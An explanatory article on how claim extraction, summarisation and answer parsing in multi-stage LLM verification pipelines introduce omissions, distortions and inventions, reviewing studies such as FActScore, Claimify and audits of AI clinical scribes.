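# Errors introduced by the extraction step in multi-stage LLM verification pipelines

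## How a two-stage verification pipeline works

A verification pipeline checks whether a text is correct in a series of steps, using a large language model (LLM) for at least one of them. Developers use these pipelines to score chatbots for factual accuracy and to grade AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task through a chain of actions. In many of these pipelines, one step splits the text into separate statements, shortens it, or extracts a single answer from it. A later step then judges that output without reading the original text.

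The *source* is the text being checked, and the evidence is the material the system checks it against, such as Wikipedia pages or search results. The *extraction step* turns the source into an *intermediate text*, often a list of *claims*, which are single statements that can be true or false. The *judge* is the model or program that decides whether the intermediate text is right. Fact-checking papers usually call it a verifier.

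### Why systems extract before they judge

Both long texts and single sentences can mix true and false statements. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three commercial systems write short biographies and compared the results with Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information each, and in 40% of the sentences Wikipedia supported some pieces but not others. A single label for the whole text hides this mixture. If every fact must be supported, a biography with two thirds of its facts right scores zero, the same as one with a tenth right.

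Evidence is also easier to find for a single statement, such as "The bridge opened in 1932", than for a page of prose about the bridge, because the statement can be used as a search query.

The case for splitting is more mixed when it comes to money, time and computation. Checking a short claim against a few passages is a small job for a judge, and automatic checking is far cheaper than human checking, for which Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography. But the small jobs add up. According to Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, in *VeriFastScore*, a staged pipeline can need more than 100 seconds for one response. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that several pipelines used per response. A system called SAFE used 49,622, while their own design used 5,615. Their design extracts claims from larger chunks of text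 and skips the evidence search for claims the extracting model is already confident about.

### Extract, retrieve, judge, combine

Researchers call the standard design *decompose-then-verify*. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) divides it into four stages: a model splits the source into claims, the system retrieves evidence for each claim, a judge compares each claim with its evidence, and a formula combines the results into a score or a verdict. Wan and colleagues describe this as the prevailing approach to checking long answers. It was still in use in 2026, when *VetScore* applied it to long answers about veterinary medicine.

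The pattern spread from a few designs, the first of which was FActScore. In FActScore, a program splits a biography into sentences, and InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, breaks each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. In the basic version, the system fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and gives them to the judge with one atomic fact and the question "True or False?". If the biography yields *n* atomic facts and the evidence supports *S* of them, the score is *S/n*.

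Some of those atomic facts make no sense alone. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", which FActScore extracted from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. The unclear "his" does no harm when every search is limited to Flaherty's page, but when the search covers the whole web, the sentence doesn't specify whose credits to look for.

SAFE, which a team led by Wei published in 2024, searches the whole web. According to Song and colleagues, it keeps FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged and adds two steps. A model rewrites each claim to replace vague references, then decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check. The rewriting is a form of *decontextualisation*, which means wording a claim so that it keeps its original meaning when read alone. The relevance check also throws out some claims that deserve checking.

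VeriScore combines these steps into one. Its extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, writes self-contained claims, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. VeriScore then searches Google for the exact text of each claim. The judge reads up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short snippet, and labels the claim "supported" or "unsupported".

The designs also differ in how they combine the answers. FActScore's share of supported claims rewards a model that says very little, so SAFE and VeriScore use a measure called F1@K, which joins two quantities:

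- precision, *P = S/n*
- recall, *R = min(S/K, 1)*, where *K* is the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer

The score is *2PR/(P + R)*, or zero if no claim has support. VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims its extractor finds in the responses for each subject area. Wan and colleagues object that this is circular, because *K* then depends on the output of the pipeline it is meant to help score.

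Other systems give the whole text a yes-or-no verdict. *Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025) describes the strict rule, under which a text passes only if all its claims pass. Hu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the judge's claim scores, which low values pull down strongly, and pass the text if the result exceeds 0.5. They avoid using the lowest claim score, which would be similar to the strict rule, because a single error by the judge could then make the whole text fail.

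### Summaries and parsed answers

In a *summarise-then-judge* pipeline, the intermediate text is a shortened version of the source rather than a list of claims, and the judge reads that version. The need for this is clearest with AI agents, whose logs can run to many pages of tool output, web content and error messages. LiteTrajEval, the system in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026), fits each log into a fixed number of characters before an LLM judge reads it. It compacts the output of each step, removes material that repeats earlier steps, and gives every remaining step a share of the character limit. Because LiteTrajEval shortens logs with fixed rules, it cannot make things up at this stage as a model can, but it can still remove information the judge needs.

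*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses a model to compress a coding agent's log into four fields: the goal, the context the agent explored, the edits it made, and an overview of its path. The model is instructed to describe visible actions without inferring whether they were correct. The summaries help train a predictor of benchmark scores and do not go to a judge. The predictor still depends on the extraction step, as a judge would, because it learns from the summaries and not from the logs.

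The third form is *parse-then-grade*, in which a program or model extracts a short, structured item from a longer text and a second component grades it. For example, a mathematics benchmark may take the last number in a reply and compare it with an answer key. A model may also translate a theorem from English into a proof checker's formal language, and the proof checker then checks the translated theorem.

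The other forms also involve parsing. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents, requires the judge to end its reply with the word TRUE or FALSE in double square brackets. When FActScore cannot read the judge's probabilities, it searches the reply for the word "True" or "False". In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) compared extraction methods, two of which had no fixed format for declining to extract anything. If the program found no claims in the output, they assumed that the model had found no factual claims in the sentence. That is a sensible working rule, but it records a formatting failure the same way as a sentence without factual claims.

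### One passage, four extractions

Suppose that a pipeline has to check this invented passage:

> The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1932. It is 410 metres long. It carries two lanes of traffic. The flood of 1987 may have weakened its eastern pier.

The evidence is the town's records. They match the passage on the opening year and the two lanes, but give the length as 310 metres. They also include an inspector's report that the flood may have weakened the eastern pier, though nobody ever confirmed the damage. So the passage contains one false statement, about the length, and one properly hedged statement, about the pier. It should fail a strict check, though three quarters of its claims should be supported.

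In the table below, the judge makes no mistakes and always has the right records. Only the extraction changes.

| Extraction | What the judge receives | Claims with support | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | All four statements, hedge included | 3 of 4 (75%) | Fail |
| Omission | The opening year, the lanes and the pier; no length | 3 of 3 (100%) | Pass |
| Distortion | All four, but the last now reads "The flood of 1987 weakened its eastern pier" | 2 of 4 (50%) | Fail |
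| Invention | All four, plus "The town closed the bridge for repairs in 1988" | 3 of 5 (60%) | Fail |

An *omission* is information in the source that the check needs but the intermediate text lacks. If the passage had called the bridge beautiful, the check would not have needed that remark, so an extractor could have dropped it without harm. VeriScore drops such remarks on purpose. Here the extractor dropped the false statement, so the passage passes with a perfect score despite its error.

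In a *distortion*, the intermediate text changes the meaning of something the source says. If the extraction step turns "may have weakened" into "weakened", the claim fails, because the records support only the hedged version. The strict verdict is still right, because the length claim fails anyway, but the score drops and the list of errors includes a statement the writer took care not to make. A distortion can also hide an error. If the extracting model uses what it learned about the bridge in training and writes 310 metres instead of the passage's 410, all four claims are supported and the passage passes.

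An *invention* is an extracted claim with no basis in the source. The records list no closure in 1988, so the passage's score drops because of a claim it never contained. If the invented claim had been true, the score would have risen to 4 of 5, or 80%. Metropolitansky and Larson describe related measurable properties, including *entailment* (a claim must be true whenever the source is true) and *coverage* (how much of the checkable content the claims capture).

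### Four places where an error can start

The false length is an *error in the source*, which the pipeline is meant to find. The other errors are made by the pipeline itself. If the extractor drops the length, that is an *extraction error*. If the extractor keeps the length but the search returns records for a different bridge, that is a *retrieval error*. If the judge receives the right record, which gives 310 metres, and still accepts 410, that is a *judging error*. Any of these pipeline errors can lead to the same wrong verdict, so a developer cannot tell from overall accuracy which part to repair.

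Min and colleagues sorted 30 wrong verdicts from their best judge by cause:

| Cause | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| The retrieved passages held no direct evidence | 70% |
| Other passages distracted the judge | 17% |
| The atomic fact depended on missing context | 7% |
| The judge erred even with the right passage | 3% |
| The human label was wrong | 3% |

Human experts had already corrected the atomic facts used to measure the judge, so most extraction errors could not appear in these figures. The 7% for missing context is the small part that remained. The figures therefore make retrieval look like the weak point and understate the effect of extraction.

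Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced errors in more detail and found a different weak point. They ran 293 claims through a fact-checker, at first with small collections of evidence in which the right passage was easy to find. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, and in 33 of those cases the judge had received the complete evidence. In 15 of the 33, the judge reached no decision. In the other 18, automatic rules that check the judge's reply for consistency overturned its decision. For example, one claim said that the Labor Day holiday is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge's reasoning correctly refuted the claim, but its verdict field read "supported", and the rules changed the answer to "not enough information" because they found no supporting passage. When the team switched to full-sized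 evidence collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, so retrieval does matter when the evidence is hard to find.

This study also starts from finished claims. Its stages are retrieval, search control, selection and judgement, with no extraction step. These two careful studies of where fact-checkers fail therefore cover little or nothing of extraction, the first stage of pipelines that split long texts. Looking only at extraction would also be a mistake. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which trains a model to split text better, reports that retrieval and judging still introduce errors after the improvement.

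An extraction error can also look like a retrieval error. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which one speaker favors free markets and John Smith supports government regulations. An extractor reduces it to "John Smith supports government regulations". The search then finds evidence that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the judge rejects the claim. Someone inspecting this case will see evidence on the wrong subject and may blame the search, even though the results matched the query.

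### A correct judge can return a wrong verdict

In the John Smith case, the judge correctly reported a conflict between the claim and the evidence. The verdict is still wrong about the source, because the judge was never given the source. Most such pipelines are designed this way. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, the LLM that labels each claim receives the user's question, a reference answer, the retrieved evidence and the claim, but not the generated answer from which the claim came.

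A better judge does not help much with this. Zheng and Lee point out that after a wrong split, even perfect judgements of the pieces can produce a wrong verdict on the whole. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) states that a later verifier can keep, demote or rescue an extracted span, but cannot insert one that the extractor never selected.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, demonstrated the same limit in an experiment with an AI agent at a simulated support desk. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs and showed a judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, and the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of them. It flagged the clean runs at the same rate, because its input was identical, so it was only guessing. When told to check each step of the run, the same model caught every fault of those four types and flagged none of 100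 clean runs, which shows that it had lacked information rather than ability. The experiment didn't involve an extracting model, but a final reply stands in for a run much as a list of claims stands in for an essay.

When the judge receives the three true claims extracted from the bridge passage and returns "pass", testing the judge would reveal no error. Someone has to compare the claims with the passage to find anything the extraction step omitted, distorted or invented. How often these errors occur and how they affect the final verdict have to be measured, and both bear on how a developer should audit the extraction step.

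## Measuring what an extractor drops, changes or adds

A person can check extracted claims against a few answers by hand, but a study of thousands of sentences needs definitions exact enough for a model to apply. Metropolitansky and Larson, of Microsoft, published such definitions at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025. They also built an extractor called Claimify and compared it with older extractors.

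### Entailment, coverage and context

A claim passes the test for *entailment* if it must be true whenever the source is true, regardless of facts outside the source. If the source says the Ostrey Bridge is 410 metres long and the extractor writes 310, the claim fails, even though the town's records give 310. The invented closure in 1988 also fails. A claim that fails is therefore a distortion or an invention, but the test doesn't distinguish between them.

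This test does not detect omissions, so an extractor that returns only the bridge's opening year gets a perfect entailment score. Vague claims also pass. "The Ostrey Bridge is more than 300 metres long" follows from the passage, and the records support it, so a judge would accept it and the false figure of 410 would go undetected.

*Coverage* measures whether the claims capture all the verifiable information in the source and leave out whatever nobody could verify. Most earlier studies measured it by sentence, counting a sentence as covered if it contained a factual claim and the extractor returned at least one claim. Metropolitansky and Larson show the weakness of this method with the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". One extractor might return two claims, that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes, while another might return that it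 has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. Sentence-level coverage would give both extractors full marks.

Element-level coverage splits the sentence into separate pieces of information, or elements. A model marks each element as verifiable or unverifiable, then checks whether the claims capture it. Recall is the share of verifiable elements that the claims capture. Precision drops when the claims explicitly include unverifiable elements, such as "iconic". The extractor that wrote "numerous" now loses recall for omitting the numbers and precision for including the opinion.

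Extracting an accurate claim from its paragraph can remove context it needs. The usual definition of *decontextualisation* requires a claim to be understandable on its own and to keep the meaning it had in context. The John Smith claim fails this requirement but passes the entailment test, because a sentence about his support for government regulations on a podcast entails that he supports government regulations. Metropolitansky and Larson consider the usual definition too subjective to apply consistently, so they replaced it with a test of whether the missing context changes the verdict.

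| Measure | Error it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Distortion and invention | Omission, and claims that are true but too vague |
| Element-level coverage | Omission, including lost detail | Inventions, because the elements come only from the source |
| Decontextualisation | Distortion through lost context | Anything the extractor dropped entirely |

They left out *atomicity*, the requirement that each claim contain a single piece of information. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits easily into one claim per state. But an extractor could go on to derive "California has implemented a ban" and then "California exists", and the definition doesn't specify where to stop. Earlier studies had also found that finer splitting does not consistently improve fact-checking.

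Leaving atomicity out is sensible, but the coverage measure has the same difficulty, because someone still has to decide how large an element is. An evaluator that splits a sentence more finely can find more missing pieces. This makes the absolute recall figures less reliable than the comparison between extractors, which is fair on this point because all of them were measured against the same elements.

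### How Claimify works

The test material was BingCheck, a collection of 396 long answers by Microsoft Copilot, formerly called Bing Chat. The answers cover many subjects and mix facts with advice, opinion and bullet-point lists. A program split them into 6,490 sentences. Three annotators, one of them an author of the study, marked whether each sentence contained a factual claim.

The two annotators struggled to agree at first, scoring only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha in the first practice round (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their score rose to 0.72 in the final round, and to 0.86 for sentences on which both were confident. Outside the practice rounds, the author settled the disagreements.

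Claimify processes an answer in four stages:

1. A program splits the answer into sentences and attaches context to each one. In the experiment this was the five preceding sentences, plus the five following ones for the selection stage.
2. In *selection*, a model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the rest. From a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it keeps the number and drops the adjective. The model answers three times, and the sentence goes forward if at least two answers find verifiable content.
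3. In *disambiguation*, the model looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning and tries to settle the meaning from the question and the context. Here too, at least two of three attempts must succeed.
4. In *decomposition*, the model splits the clarified sentence into claims that a fact-checker can read alone.

Claimify's third stage is unusual because it resolves an ambiguous sentence only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. For example, a sentence might say that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. This could mean that each company did both, or that each did one. If the context shows that Company A builds solar panels and Company B saves water on farms, most readers would choose the second meaning, so Claimify uses that one. If the context calls both companies "environmental pioneers", readers can't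 tell which meaning is right, and Claimify extracts nothing.

When Claimify cannot resolve an ambiguity in a sentence, it discards the whole sentence, including any part that was clear. This avoids a possible distortion but guarantees an omission. One discarded sentence reported CNN's view that solar power is among the best potential solutions to the climate crisis, and added that solar could dominate the US grid within 10 years. The model could not determine when the 10 years began or whether the forecast was CNN's, so Claimify also discarded the first half, which was checkable.

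In the decomposition stage, when the model adds something that the sentence only implies, it puts the addition in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A judge or human reviewer can then see which words were inferred. Metropolitansky and Larson regard inferred content as less reliable than explicit content, but they do not report how often the bracketed words were wrong.

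### What the extractors kept

The comparison included three other extractors: VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, which splits and rewrites each sentence with a single prompt. All four used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Together they produced 73,229 claims, not counting duplicates.

| | Claimify | VeriScore | SAFE | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 12,533 | 7,475 | 24,185 | 29,036 |
| Sentences with at least one claim | 58.3% | 40.4% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
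| Entailed claims | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.6% | 89.1% |
| Sentence-level recall | 93.9% | 67.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Element-level recall | 87.6% | 56.1% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Element-level precision | 96.7% | 98.6% | 81.7% | 81.2% |

The difference in entailment between Claimify and VeriScore is small enough to be chance. DnD is clearly worse, with 10.9% of its claims (about 3,000) failing, compared with about 60 claims for VeriScore. This is connected to DnD's recall, which is the highest. DnD extracted something from almost every sentence, while the annotators found factual claims in only 63% of the sentences used for the coverage test. As a result, DnD missed little but extracted a lot that it should have left out.

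Sentence-level coverage can make an extractor seem more complete than it is. SAFE extracted something from 99.5% of the sentences that contained a factual claim, but it missed about one verifiable element in eight.

VeriScore's 56.1% is low partly because it filters out unverifiable content more strictly than the annotators did. For a developer who wants every factual statement checked, the missing 44% are still omissions.

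Claimify had an advantage on coverage because the instructions for its selection stage share several rules and examples with the annotators' guidelines. Both, for instance, list "Technological progress should be inclusive" as a sentence with nothing to verify. Claimify was therefore given criteria close to those used to score it, while the other methods used different definitions. This probably explains part of its lead in deciding which sentences to process, where its accuracy was 91.8% and the next best method's was 81.6%. It explains less of the entailment results, which don't depend on the annotators' labels.

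The coverage test also left out every sentence that Claimify rejected as ambiguous, but the published counts suggest that this did not inflate Claimify's score by much. The test used 5,900 of the 6,490 sentences, leaving out about 9%. About 8% of all sentences were unusable for other reasons, such as being headings or references, so only about 1% were usable sentences that Claimify rejected. If all of those contained a factual claim, counting them as misses would lower Claimify's sentence-level recall by about two percentage points.

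### Does missing context change the verdict?

To test a claim C for missing context, a model writes C_max, a version of C with as much context from the source as possible. For the John Smith claim, C_max would add that the remark came from the latest episode of Jane Doe's podcast on electric vehicles. C_max must entail C, so it can add detail but can't contradict the original. If C already contains all the available context, the test stops.

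Otherwise the system searches separately for evidence on C and on C_max, and a judge decides whether each has support. If C does, the judge also checks whether the evidence found for C supports C_max. The aim is to ignore harmless vagueness. For example, the claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount doesn't name the court, but only one court fits, and a search will find it.

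The shares below are ranges across the four extractors and two search set-ups, one using Google and the other Bing.

| C, with its own evidence | C_max, with its own evidence | C_max, with C's evidence | Share of claims | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C already complete | – | – | 10.4–16.3% | Desirable |
| Supported | Supported | Supported | 47.6–51.7% | Desirable |
| Supported | Supported | Unsupported | 7.0–9.8% | Undesirable |
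| Supported | Unsupported | Supported | 5.3–6.5% | Desirable |
| Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported | 6.5–8.2% | Undesirable |
| Unsupported | Supported | – | 4.4–5.9% | Undesirable |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | – | 8.4–11.4% | Desirable |

Between 19% and 22% of the results were undesirable, depending on the extractor and the search engine. Claimify had the lowest rate in both set-ups, though with Bing its lead over VeriScore could be due to chance.

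The verdict didn't change in about 40% of these undesirable cases. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate them with the sentence "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", which an extractor shortens to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search on the short claim might find a John Miller who designs buildings, while a search on the full sentence would find Stephen Miller, Trump's adviser. Both versions have support, so the verdict is right, but anyone who reads the evidence for the short one would be reading about a different man.

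The verdict changed for 11.5 to 13.5% of claims. Some of these changes must be noise from the search and the judge, and the table shows roughly how much. In 5.3 to 6.5% of cases, the evidence found for C supported C_max, but the separate search for C_max produced no support, so the system either failed to find the supporting evidence or misread it. This happened for about one in ten of all the claims where C's evidence supported C_max, even though only the wording had changed.

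The reverse case, in which C_max had support and C had none, made up 4.4 to 5.9% of claims. C_max entails C, so if C_max is true, C is too, and the lack of support for C can't mean that C is false. The rate is so close to that of the opposite failure that random search errors could account for nearly all of it. C may also have made a worse search query because it is vaguer, which would be a real harm from the lost context.

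In the remaining 6.5 to 8.2%, C had support and C_max had none from either search, so a detail missing from C could have let a false statement pass. But C_max was also at a disadvantage because it contains more details than C, and the judge had instructions to reject a statement if any part lacked support. The judge also received only short snippets from the search results. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 outputs of the step that writes C_max and found three that included information from outside the source, such as a list of African drums that the answer never mentioned.

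So missing context probably changed fewer verdicts than the headline figure suggests, perhaps only a few in a hundred. It would have helped to search twice for the same unchanged claim and count how often the verdict flips, but the study reports no such control. The close agreement between Google and Bing doesn't replace it, because two noisy searches can have the same overall error rate.

The test also excluded claims that had failed the entailment test and claims from sentences without factual content. These exclusions left 96% of VeriScore's claims but only 56% of DnD's, so DnD's similar result describes only the better part of its output.

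### Checking the evaluator

GPT-4o both wrote the claims and evaluated them. To test its entailment judgements, Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims, 20 from each extractor, without looking at the model's answers. GPT-4o's judgements differed from their labels on five claims. A smaller model built specifically to judge entailment differed on 32 when given only the source sentence and on 12 when also given the context.

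GPT-4o was wrong in five of 80 cases (6%), which is several times the error rate of 1% or less that it reported for Claimify and VeriScore.

In two of the five mistakes, GPT-4o rejected a claim that the source entailed, and in the other three it accepted a claim that the source did not entail. At the reported rates, a sample of this size would contain only about three claims that GPT-4o marked as failures, so it may have missed as many real failures as it flagged. Eighty claims are too few to establish this, but they are enough to make the 99% figure uncertain. The finding that DnD scores lower is more secure, because errors of this size are unlikely to produce a 10-point gap unless the evaluator was also biased against DnD.

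One of the accepted claims shows the risk of using the same model to extract and evaluate claims. The source mentioned the Curiosity rover on Mars, and the extractor wrote "NASA's Curiosity rover". The addition is true but isn't in the source. GPT-4o had learned that the rover belongs to NASA, and apparently for that reason it didn't flag the addition when evaluating the claim. A different model might also miss it, since the fact is common knowledge, so an obscure addition would better test whether changing models helps.

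The coverage measure has a related problem, because its list of elements also comes from an extraction step. Metropolitansky and Larson inspected the lists for 80 sentences and accepted 76. Two of the four faulty lists left something out. In one case, the source stated that Google's policy of letting employees spend 20% of their time on their own projects had led to Gmail, Google News and Google Maps. The elements included the policy and the products but not the connection between them, so if an extractor also omits that connection, its recall doesn't fall.

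They also reviewed 806 of GPT-4o's decisions about whether the claims covered an element, and disagreed with 25. In 24 of those, GPT-4o had credited coverage that wasn't there, which would make recall look too high. Other errors made recall look too low, because a few elements came from a neighbouring sentence and no extractor could fairly have included them. The element-level figures cover only the 81% of sentences on which the model and the annotators agreed about whether there was verifiable content. The figures exclude the other 19%, where an extractor could easily go wrong.

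There are ways to correct a measured rate for an imperfect evaluator, but they need more human labels than this study collected.

### Hand checks from 2026

The GPT-4o scores above are out of date because the model is now two years old. Two teams have since checked newer extractors by hand.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's consistency across repeated answers reveals its mistakes. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split answers into claims. Two authors then read 410 claims from 15 answers, three each about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They found 409 claims faithful to the answer, though 13 of these made sense only with the surrounding context. They also found three claims that Gemini should have extracted but didn't.

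*VetScore* checked 120 segments of veterinary answers, mostly single sentences, that the newer Gemini 3 Flash had split into claims. It found problems in 11 segments, or 9%. In five the meaning had shifted, and in three the model had not split the text far enough. Two had unresolved references such as "the same cohort", and one produced uninformative claims. The check found no omissions or inventions, and correcting the 11 segments by hand barely changed the average score.

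| Check | Extractor's model | Evaluator | Changed or added | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitansky and Larson | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.8–10.9% of claims | 7.8–43.9% of verifiable elements |
| Bouchard and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two authors | 1 of 410 claims | 3 claims |
| *VetScore* | Gemini 3 Flash | The authors | 5 of 120 segments | None |

The figures for changed and added content are closer when both are counted per claim. A segment in *VetScore* contains about four claims, so the 120 segments probably produced around 500. At least three of those would fail Metropolitansky and Larson's entailment test. One source sentence linked a higher risk of early death to old age combined with a structural brain lesion, and the extractor added separate claims that each factor alone signals that risk. Another sentence called the evidence for low-dose ketamine in horses with abdominal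 pain limited, and the extractor turned this into a claim that vets use the drug for that purpose. Three in 500 is 0.6%, about the same as the best results with GPT-4o.

One error in 410 claims does not prove an improvement either. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 410 would still contain at most one error about one time in twelve. The claims also come from only 15 answers, so they are weaker evidence than 410 independent claims would be.

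Claimify missed 12% of the verifiable elements, while Bouchard and colleagues found less than 1% of the claims missing. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and better models probably explain part of it. The extraction prompt in *VetScore* produced few flaws even though it is only a few lines long, while Claimify's instructions to GPT-4o are several pages long.

Filtering also explains some of the gap. Claimify and VeriScore are designed to discard unverifiable content, and they sometimes discard facts with it. The two newer extractors were not meant to filter. But SAFE and DnD kept nearly everything and missed 13% and 8% of the verifiable elements, respectively, so filtering can't explain all of it.

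One of the newer studies also used texts that were easier to extract claims from. Bouchard and colleagues used answers to requests for a biography or for facts about a well-documented topic. The Copilot answers, by contrast, contain many list items such as "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be a recommendation or a report of what some company did. The introduction to the list would show which is meant, but in a long list it may fall outside the five sentences that Claimify reads.

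The number of omissions also depends on what counts as missing. A person who reads an answer beside a list of claims will probably notice an absent claim more readily than an absent detail. Element-level scoring counts missing details, and it can also count lost connections between facts. Metropolitansky and Larson, for example, ruled that a statement about gene therapy was not covered because the claims gave the therapy's aims and method separately and none connected them. *VetScore* reports no omissions, but two of its five cases of drifted meaning are lost connections of this kind, one causal and one between a conclusion and its evidence. Under the stricter standard, they would probably count as omissions.

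Any guess here, including mine, would be worth little without a direct comparison in which GPT-4o and a 2026 model split the same answers and reviewers from outside the project check the lists without knowing which model wrote which. Neither of the newer studies attempted this. Both teams checked the splitting mainly to make sure they could rely on it for the rest of their work.

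## Omission: how often facts are left out and why it is hard to notice

The 2026 hand checks of claim splitting found few missing claims. But a list of claims can be as long as its source text, while a summary has to be shorter and so must leave something out. The most closely studied summaries are medical. AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The consultation corresponds to the source, the note to the intermediate text, and the next doctor, who reads only the note, to the judge.

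### When a missing fact counts as an omission

A fact may be missing because the writer reasonably chose to leave it out, as writers do with most of a long source. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used a model to compare 2.9 million sentences from hospital records with clinicians' summaries of the same admissions. The model classified 63.5% of the sentences as supporting nothing in the summary.

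A rule may also cause an omission. For example, the filters that remove opinions in VeriScore and Claimify sometimes remove facts along with them.

What remains is accidental loss: the reader needed the fact, no rule excluded it, and the model dropped it anyway.

Whether a fact missing from a text counts as an omission depends on the purpose of the check. Suppose a doctor presses below a patient's right ribs, and the pain stops the patient from breathing in. This is a positive Murphy's sign, which points to an inflamed gallbladder. The AI-written note doesn't mention the sign under "Examination", but "Impression" includes "likely gallbladder inflammation, Murphy's sign positive". If the purpose is to check whether the note as a whole supports the diagnosis, nothing is missing. If a surgeon will read only the examination section, the most important finding is missing. If the check is about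 the patient's allergies, the sign doesn't matter. The consultation and the note are the same in all three cases, so comparing the two texts alone can't show whether there is an omission.

### Audits of AI-written clinical notes

Human reviewers have usually found that omission is the most common error in AI-written medical notes. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) studied notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial scribes on scripted consultations. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes on 14 simulated consultations. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven products on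 eight scenarios, and omissions were again the most common error.

A fifth audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), got a much lower figure. It ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The table gives its result beside the earlier ones, as reported.

| Audit | Who counted the errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
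| Kernberg and colleagues | Two clinical experts with a list of required elements | 86.3% |
| Biro and colleagues | Medical residents, with two reviewers sorting the errors | 83% and 54% (two products) |
| Anderson and colleagues | Graders with a list of key elements for each case | 76.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models with instructions to refute each error | 23.1% |

The percentage of errors that are omissions doesn't measure how often facts are left out. If a scribe leaves out five facts per note and invents one, 83% of its errors are omissions. If it invented five, that figure would fall to 50%, even though it would leave out just as many facts and the notes would be worse. The number of omissions can also be high. Kernberg and colleagues counted 23.6 errors per case, which works out to about 20 omissions.

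The low share in the 2026 audit comes mostly from its method, which searched broadly for errors and then confirmed them strictly. Claude Opus 5 checked every note 12 times, looking for one specific kind of error in each of 11 passes and for any other errors in the remaining pass. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute each one, and a third model settled their disagreements. This process confirmed only 618 errors, 143 of which were omissions.

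In the search for omissions, 6.1% of proposed errors survived attempts to refute them, compared with 24.6% in the search for invented content. A model can check whether a drug appears in the transcript, but whether a note should have mentioned that the patient lives alone is a matter of judgement. A model instructed to refute any error it defensibly can will usually find grounds to reject such an omission. Fox and colleagues calculate that omissions would have been the largest class of error if they had survived as often as inventions.

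They also had a model re-read 40 of the rejected omissions:

| Reason for the rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| The fact was not important enough | 17 |
| The fact appeared elsewhere in the note | 10 |
| A note of this kind did not need the fact | 9 |
| The rejection was a mistake | 3 |
| The fact was never in the transcript | 1 |

At least a quarter of these rejections therefore depended on the question in the Murphy's sign example. This audit counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, while one widely used annotation scheme counts it as missing unless it appears in the right section.

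To measure the effect of strictness, the team had Claude Opus 5 review the proposed errors in 115 of the notes again, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of proposed errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one error of any kind was 27.8% under the full strict procedure and 96.5% under the lenient instruction.

Under the strict standard, 15.4% of the 565 notes contained an omission. An earlier pilot, in which physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, found a similar rate of 18%. Both counts are conservative, so 15% is better read as a minimum, and the agreement between them doesn't show that either is right.

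Some of these omissions seem to result from the note's format rather than from chance. In 22 consultations, one scribe left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated aloud. In one of these, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the resulting advice and not the diagnosis. The problem occurred with both of that scribe's note templates and was not among the main failures of the other two products.

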